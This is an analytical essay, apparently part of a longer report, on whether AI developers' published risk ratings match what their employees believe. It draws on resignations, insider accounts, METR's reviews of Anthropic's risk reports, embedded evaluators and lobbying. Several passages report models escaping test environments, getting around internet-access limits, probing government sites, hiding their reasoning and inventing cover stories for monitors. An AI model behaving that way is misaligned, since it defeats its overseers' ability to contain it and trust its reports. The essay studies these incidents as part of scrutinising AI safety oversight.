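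Coxon thought Anthropic's staff believed in the danger, and he objected to their decision to carry on. His account therefore does not describe a gap between public statements and private beliefs. His remark about OpenAI is more suggestive of one. If most of its employees don't take the danger seriously, Altman's public warnings have been more alarming than his staff's private judgement. But this is one former employee's impression of a large company, and Altman may have believed his own warnings.

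Nolan quotes no official reply from Anthropic, but two of its team leaders publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger did so in the reply that gave his estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, an average of the whole staff's estimates would understate the leadership's.

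The leaders had already said much of this in public. Amodei had given his range of 10 to 25% three years earlier. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky. He favored voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all developers.

### David Robinson

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, so he was better placed than most to notice a gap between the company's published risk estimates and its internal beliefs. He left after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

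In the passages of the essay that journalists quoted, Robinson accuses OpenAI of taking too little care, but he does not say that any safety report was false. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", which suggests that he did not suspect them of lying.

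A Chinese account of the essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), gives more of Robinson's reasons. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety, or managing risk in the financial system. He also described a second failure after the Hugging Face break-in, when a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was meant to shut the model down, but it only alerted staff. OpenAI had reported this failure itself, so it is evidence of poor safeguards rather than concealment.

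Robinson didn't mention any false reports, but this is only modest evidence that there were none. Mentioning them would have meant accusing himself, and he may still have a duty of confidentiality to the company. OpenAI's framework also rates capabilities rather than risk, so he could have thought every report was accurate while privately believing that the risk was far too high.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Constantin notes that the company had shelved a model's launch that week after the model failed its safety tests. Robinson evidently finds the reassurance unconvincing, but it would be insincere only if the people who approved it privately agreed with him.

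At least one OpenAI board member sounded closer to Robinson than to the company's spokesperson. According to 凤凰网, Robinson cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Anyone comparing OpenAI's published position with its leaders' beliefs has to decide which of these public statements to treat as the published position.

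### The unreleased models

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and some hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

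These beliefs seem to contradict Anthropic's August rating of "low", but the rating described the company's position on 15 July, and Mills's sources may have been worried about newer models. A model can also be too dangerous to release and still pose a low risk while the company keeps it internal. That explanation works less well if the model is hard to contain, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If Anthropic rates the models that alarmed these employees "low" and the employees haven't changed their minds, that will be much stronger evidence of a gap between the company's ratings and its staff's beliefs.

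In the replies Mills quotes, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed that employees are worried. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Several employees also told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. If the employees are right, the executives may sincerely believe reassuring estimates that their staff reject, as Vaughan thought NASA's managers did. The employees' account seems to conflict with Marks's claim that senior people are the most concerned, but he may have meant senior researchers rather than executives, or the complaint may have come mainly from OpenAI.

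Mills acknowledges that the general fear was already public. In September, Hubinger had written that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman had called Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The sources went further, saying that existing models were proving hard to control.

### Surveys and signatures

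A survey of each developer's staff could show whether these witnesses are typical, but the best-known surveys cover a much wider group. In a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Nolan reports that the figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI.

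The second figure should be lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The difference must therefore come from the wording or from who answered each question. If a change of wording can double the typical answer, a company that publishes 5% while its staff say 10% may not have a gap between its published estimate and what its staff believe. Nolan also notes that the 10% is close to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger's figure covers a single decade, while the survey question had no deadline.

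Anthropic has polled a few employees, but on the narrower question of when AI could automate research. The largest measure of opinion inside the companies is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter shows that concern extends well beyond a handful of people who resigned, but it doesn't show how likely the signatories think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% has as good a reason to want these tools as someone who puts it at 50%.

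Earlier signs of staff opinion pointed the other way. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. The following June, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described most employees as seemingly content. But in 2023 employees had money as well as safety to consider, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a high price and the firing put the sale in doubt.

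### Private messages in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission. The dispute made public many private messages from OpenAI's early years, which outsiders can compare with what the same people said publicly at the time.

Altman's messages about the danger of AI match his public statements. Three months after his February 2015 blog post about the "greatest threat", he told Musk by email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email shows a competitive motive, but nothing in it suggests he privately thought the danger was smaller.

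OpenAI's founders were less candid about openness. When they launched it in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, warned Musk, Altman and a fourth founder that sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

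This comes close to a gap, because the founders privately discussed a risk that their launch announcement didn't mention, and they had a practical reason to keep sounding open. But nobody gave a probability, and encouraging researchers to publish isn't a promise that they always can. OpenAI stated publicly in its 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing.

In October 2025, Sutskever also testified in the case. He confirmed that he had written a memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and said that much of his evidence had come from another executive. OpenAI has said a law firm's review found that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal, though Tech Brew notes that the review never produced a written report. The accusation is a reason to treat Altman's assurances with care, but it concerns his dealings with colleagues,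 not any estimate of risk.

The messages are not a fair sample of what the founders said to each other, because both sides in a lawsuit release the documents that help them. OpenAI, for example, published the exchange about openness to show that Musk had agreed.

### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who resign in protest are probably more worried than those who stay. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 900 put the risk of a catastrophe at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. The average is 4.8%. If ten of the worried employees and three of the others speak out, the public hears an average estimate of about 24%. Outsiders would greatly overestimate how worried the typical employee is, but they would also have heard from only a tenth of the employees who put the risk at 30%.

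Some of the most alarming figures come from people who left AI companies long ago. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. Irving has since been chief scientist at the UK government's AI safety institute, so his estimate is informed, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI's current staff believe.

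Much of what insiders say about risk comes from safety researchers. They know more than most of their colleagues about how models misbehave, but people who fear AI are also more likely to choose safety work. Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who have left OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had gone. As these more worried employees leave, the remaining staff become less worried on average, so a gap between published estimates and internal beliefs could close even if nobody changes their mind.

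Anonymity lets current employees speak, but it makes their accounts hard to weigh. Readers can't tell how many of Mills's sources work at each company or saw the tests themselves. If twenty people heard about the same test in the same meeting, their accounts aren't independent and should count for much less than twenty separate ones.

Confidentiality terms keep other people quiet. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an exit agreement promising not to criticize the company. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. In autumn 2026, it dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) describes them as safety researchers. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the public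 couldn't judge the decision without knowing what kind of information was involved. Even if the dismissals were fair, they give other employees a reason to be careful, and whistleblower law protects only some disclosures.

Owning shares gives employees a reason to stay quiet, but perhaps not a strong one unless a contract puts the shares at risk. If an employee owns $5 million of shares and thinks a public warning has a 1% chance of cutting the price by a tenth, the expected loss is only $5,000. If the employee could forfeit the shares by speaking out, they could lose all $5 million.

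Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This disclosure would be useful but hard to interpret. Someone who has sold has less money at stake in being honest, while someone who still owns shares appears to be speaking against their own interest. But that isn't certain, because a few of Robinson's critics suspected that frightening talk about AI was a way to promote OpenAI's planned share sale.

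## Evidence from outside reviewers given internal access

Employees who speak out rarely bring company documents with them, so outsiders have to take their accounts on trust. Since 2025, some AI developers have let outside reviewers read internal documents, question staff and publish what they find. The most detailed example is METR's May 2026 review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. The case shows how a company whose staff have mixed opinions can end up publishing a reassuring summary, though METR didn't accuse anyone of lying.

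### Sixteen employees and one question

In February, Anthropic estimated a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. It argued that the model was far from automating research as a whole because it couldn't yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

Automated tests no longer gave this argument much support. The model came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set and scored 0.613 on another, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out entry-level ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

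The survey asked whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Five people chose a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic explained that the five had judged the model against an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about it on reflection.

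| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 "unlikely", 5 something else |
| After the follow-up | 15 "unlikely", 1 with no direct answer |
| Risk report's summary | "None of the participants believed" the model met the threshold |
| Risk report's rating | "Very low" |

Anthropic had already disclosed the five original answers in the system card, a technical document it publishes with each new model. It also told METR about the person who never answered directly. A company trying to hide dissent would probably have done neither. But that person's lack of a direct answer came up only in private correspondence, so readers of the published documents could not have learned about it.

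### How the wording lowered the estimate

An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to choose the same answer as one who thought the chance was zero. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have truthfully reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, since each would have thought it probably didn't.

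A result of zero out of 16 does limit how common the opposite view was. If a share s of all technical staff thought the model more likely than not to meet the threshold, the chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is (1 − s)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when s is about 17%, so the survey is reasonable evidence that fewer than about 17% of staff held that view. (Anthropic didn't choose people at random, though. It deliberately included some from infrastructure and maintenance roles to get a broader mix.)

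The 17% is an upper limit on the share of staff who held an opinion, not on the risk of a catastrophe. To estimate that risk, we would also need to know how likely each person thought the replacement was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe after a replacement is 2%. The same survey result would then be consistent with a risk of 0.02% if everyone put the chance of replacement at 1%, or 0.8% if everyone put it at 40%.

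The survey's framing may also have nudged employees towards reassuring answers. Its title mentioned the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and its introduction said that employees' answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose and considered the framing a minor problem, but it considered the lack of any answer option below "under 50%" significant.

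Even a well-worded survey might have produced bad estimates. METR had previously run randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and the results made it skeptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In Anthropic's survey, estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. If employees misjudge the model in good faith, the company's rating may be wrong even if it matches what the company believes.

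### How the follow-up lowered it

Checking surprising answers is sensible, but checking only the alarming ones biases the count downward. Suppose a company surveys 20 people, of whom five believe a model meets some threshold and 15 don't. One in five people in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Seven people will then report that the model meets the threshold, four who mean it and three who misread. If the company checks with only those seven, it corrects the three mistakes and counts four believers. It misses the fifth, who misread the question and answered "unlikely".

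The follow-up brought the count closer to the truth, from seven to four. But the remaining error makes the model look less capable than employees think it is. If several of Anthropic's five misunderstood the question, some of the other 11 may have too, but their answers were not surprising enough to prompt a follow-up.

Social pressure could add to the bias, since defending an alarming answer in a conversation is harder than ticking a box. METR raised this concern but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It could not rule out pressure, because it had seen only Anthropic's summaries of the exchanges.

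### How the summary lowered it

Anthropic told METR that the person who never gave a direct answer "was clearly answering something different". If so, the company didn't know this person's view. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly.

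This has a modest effect on the statistics. With 15 answers, the upper limit on the share of staff who thought the model met the threshold rises from about 17% to about 18%. If the missing answer was a yes, the limit rises to about 26%. The more important problem is that readers of the risk report would not have known that almost a third of respondents had initially given a more worrying answer.

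Anthropic's risk report also left out the word "modest" when it summarized the survey, which had asked about modest improvements to the supporting software. Someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough might think that large ones would be. METR expected Anthropic to restore the word and disclose the missing answer, and it published a second version of its review on that basis.

All of these steps can happen without anyone publishing a number they don't believe. A survey designer in a hurry offers a few broad options, a manager checks the answers that look odd, and a writer condenses the result into one sentence. Each step still makes the published estimate sound more certain than the original answers justified.

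### What METR concluded

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the risk report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had done so. METR would likely have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the original risk report alone.

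Some of this outside evidence didn't exist when Anthropic published the rating in February, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that the rating was justified at the time. Anthropic had more evidence than it published, and METR found that some of the unpublished evidence pointed towards a lower risk. But METR still needed the outside evidence to be convinced of the rating.

METR also questioned a basic assumption of Anthropic's argument. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analyzed all the results while people still chose what to study, research would not be fully automated, but progress could speed up enough to create the same dangers. Even an honest answer to the question about entry-level researchers could therefore miss much of the risk.

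The review is better evidence about the quality of the rating than about whether Anthropic believed it. METR could read the survey questions and ask how the company handled the answers, but it couldn't recover probabilities that respondents were never asked for. The case for a deliberate gap is weak, because the people who wrote the rating may have thought the model obviously posed little danger and treated the survey as a formality.

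### Two versions of the August report

A later review came closer to finding a gap. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' wording on how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| Version | What Anthropic wrote about the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
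| Private | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

The public version matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt. If Anthropic privately thought there was, for example, a 30% chance that the speed-up exceeded 2, readers who took "not yet" literally would have put that chance at zero. Murphy would have called this omission a form of inconsistency, even though no number changed. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

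Companies often attach rules to round numbers, so even the difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR made its own estimate of the pace of progress during the same visit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would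 not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. That is consistent with Anthropic's public statement that the figure was below 2, but METR's range is too wide to settle the question.

In February, Anthropic wrote that it thought progress had been "relatively steady" over the previous year or so. METR later estimated that a combined measure of Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which also casts doubt on Anthropic's view. This looks like an honest error, because only about four months of the faster period had passed by February and Anthropic had stated low confidence in its own estimate.

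### What reviewers may see and publish

METR's findings depended on what Anthropic agreed to show it and let it publish. Those terms have changed a lot in just over a year.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of the report, an internal critique of it and written answers to METR's questions. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that this might be wrong and revised parts of its report.

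Nothing suggests that the original answer was insincere, but an outsider who read only the finished report would not have known about it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. These fixes improved the risk report, but they also left less evidence in the published documents of how the company originally saw the risk.

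METR also wanted to ask employees about Anthropic's answers before those employees had seen them. This is one of the few direct ways to look for a gap, and it resembles Feynman's request for written estimates from NASA's engineers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's.

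Anthropic had to approve both this review and the one of the February risk report before METR could publish them. In 2025, they had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information, not approve METR's conclusions. In 2026, Anthropic had an explicit right to veto the whole review, but METR could tell people throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything in either case.

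METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve it. But each could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information. METR first prepared a private report for each company, so a company could see its findings and then leave. If two of six companies left such an exercise after bad results, the public would read about the other four and wouldn't know that anyone had left.

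METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back when they asked for redactions. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its conclusions, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Outside reviewers can therefore soften or hedge their findings for some of the same reasons as the companies they review.

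### Embedded assessors

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company announced on 15 October that METR had begun work under this arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

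OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets narrower terms, under which each group works within an agreed scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

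Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. These limits make gaps harder to find, because a reviewer with access to one set of tests can check those tests but is unlikely to come across a memo in which another team gives a higher estimate of the risk.

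| Arrangement | Can the company veto publication? | Can it redact? | Can it delay or withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot review of Anthropic, 2025 | Not the conclusions, by informal understanding | Yes, confidential information | It reviewed the text before publication |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Yes | Yes, but METR could disclose this | It reviewed the text before publication |
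| METR's report on four companies, early 2026 | No | Yes, its own non-public information | It could withdraw silently |
| METR's staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | No | Yes, narrowly, and METR can disclose this | It can end the access |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | No | Yes, confidential information | It can request a delay |

It is progress that companies can no longer veto conclusions they dislike, but their power to redact is now more important. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

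That concern is reasonable and will be hard to avoid, because evidence that AI is speeding up research is what outsiders need to judge this risk, but it may also show rivals how to speed up their own research. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to list the kinds of evidence affected. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

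Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

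Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but they may still not look at the right evidence. The German supervisor, for example, never saw the interest rates that made banks' risk estimates look insincere.

Evaluators may also face financial pressure. METR took no payment from Anthropic for assessing the pace of progress, though it did accept free use of the company's models. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose products they rated, are a discouraging precedent.

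METR publicly rejected Anthropic's evidence in May and questioned its threshold judgement in November, which is some evidence that METR can criticize the company despite these ties. But it has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating every time. Gyges's concern about social ties applies even if everyone is honest, because people who know each other and read the same research may make the same mistakes.

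## Evidence from lobbying and costly decisions by AI developers

Anyone can watch what an AI developer does, even without the access to documents that outside reviewers have. If its leaders believe that AI could kill everyone, that belief should affect which laws they support and which models they hold back. People who have looked at AI developers' conduct disagree about whether the developers overstate the risk, understate it or broadly say what they think.

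### Three views of the warnings

The best-known accusation of overstatement came from David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in October 2025 about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He meant that the company was frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would hold back its competitors, and he blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

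Other critics think the warnings are advertising. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," writes Serazio (2026) in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. But Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. A warning that is good for business may still be what the speaker believes. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

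The opposite charge is that developers play down the risk to protect sales and avoid regulation, and they do have a reason to. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said companies should do more to explain its benefits. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, and that a man had allegedly just thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Lehane also complained that extreme predictions hadn't come true, so he may have wanted more accurate statements as well as more positive ones. By September, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the companies feared that both political parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the elections.

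The blogger Scott Alexander makes the fullest case that the leaders are sincere. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. The survey shows that people with no commercial stake can reach alarming conclusions, but not that company leaders share them.

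Alexander's evidence about the leaders' past is stronger. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017 he said on a podcast that he feared an AI arms race and hoped companies would cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026. He can't have invented these worries to promote a share sale nine years later, but he may still overstate or understate them now.

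### Lobbying

One would expect developers to lobby for regulation if they exaggerate risk to win rules that burden their rivals, and against it if they understate risk to avoid being regulated. The main tests so far have been the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, two California bills, and attempts at *federal pre-emption*, the use of national law to override state laws.

The first California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The following year, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

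| Company | SB 1047 | Federal limits on state AI laws in 2025 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed the ten-year ban | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | In favor | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | In favor | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | In favor | Refused to sign |

OpenAI's record fits poorly with the theory that it wanted rules to burden its rivals. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, and he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That month he also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. The company had already told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. When California considered SB 53, OpenAI asked the state to let developers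 comply by following federal or European rules.

OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Someone who feared extinction from AI could reasonably hold that position. But Congress hadn't passed such a law, so asking for one placed little burden on OpenAI. Its lobbying suggests that it wanted to avoid binding rules on its current products, whatever Altman believed about later ones.

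Similarly, the founders of Google's DeepMind laboratory signed the extinction statement, but Google opposed SB 1047. Meta has been more consistent, since its chief AI scientist dismissed the existential threat and the company resisted regulation. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have covered xAI, perhaps because he meant his warnings or perhaps because he liked the idea of restraining OpenAI.

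Anthropic is the developer whose lobbying best matches its warnings. It endorsed SB 53, the transparency law that California adopted in 2025. But both sincere fear and a wish to burden rivals would lead a company to support regulation, so the match doesn't show which motive Anthropic had. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, not to the startups that Sacks said Anthropic was harming. Amodei rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman publicly defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

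Still, Anthropic mostly asked for rules that would burden it little. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company supported transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic already published much of what transparency laws require, and export controls mainly hurt its Chinese competitors. In 2024 it also asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047 by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Amodei says the measures Anthropic supported were "not enough" but seemed to be all that was possible. That may be true, and if so, the company's lobbying before 2026 is weak evidence of how large its leaders think the risk is.

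### Decisions that cost money or favor

A company's sacrifices, if they are real, are better evidence of its beliefs than its endorsements. Anthropic lost political favor because of its warnings. After Sacks's attack, the company publicly reassured the administration about its politics (404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). If Anthropic had been exaggerating the danger only to win helpful rules, antagonizing the government that would write them was an odd strategy, although it could still hope for rules from the states.

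The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic evidently held to its position even though this hurt the company. But the dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, so it is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

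A developer can withhold a model from customers without giving up much. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, which seemed to be more powerful than its best public model. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell. It was also using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so it still got much of the benefit. If a company withheld a model because of the danger and also stopped using it internally, that would be much stronger evidence that it feared the model.

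OpenAI's pauses probably cost more. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September it halted training of its latest models, its second halt in three months, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today reports that OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the latest escape happened and planned to start a new one. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal.

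These pauses are evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously. But an agent that breaks into other organizations' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and trouble with regulators, so a company that thought the risk of human extinction was zero might also have paused to fix the problem.

The newspaper also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its own incidents. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the move costs $150 million a year, about 0.2% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by September. The true cost is higher because those engineers would otherwise have been building products, but it is still small for a company of that size.

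In late November, Amodei announced two more measures in an essay that also called for legislation (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will delay pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models.

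Delaying the next model by six weeks would cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion if that model would raise its revenue by a fifth. Yet the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that the proposed law would help Anthropic. They may also have bought for unrelated reasons, since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

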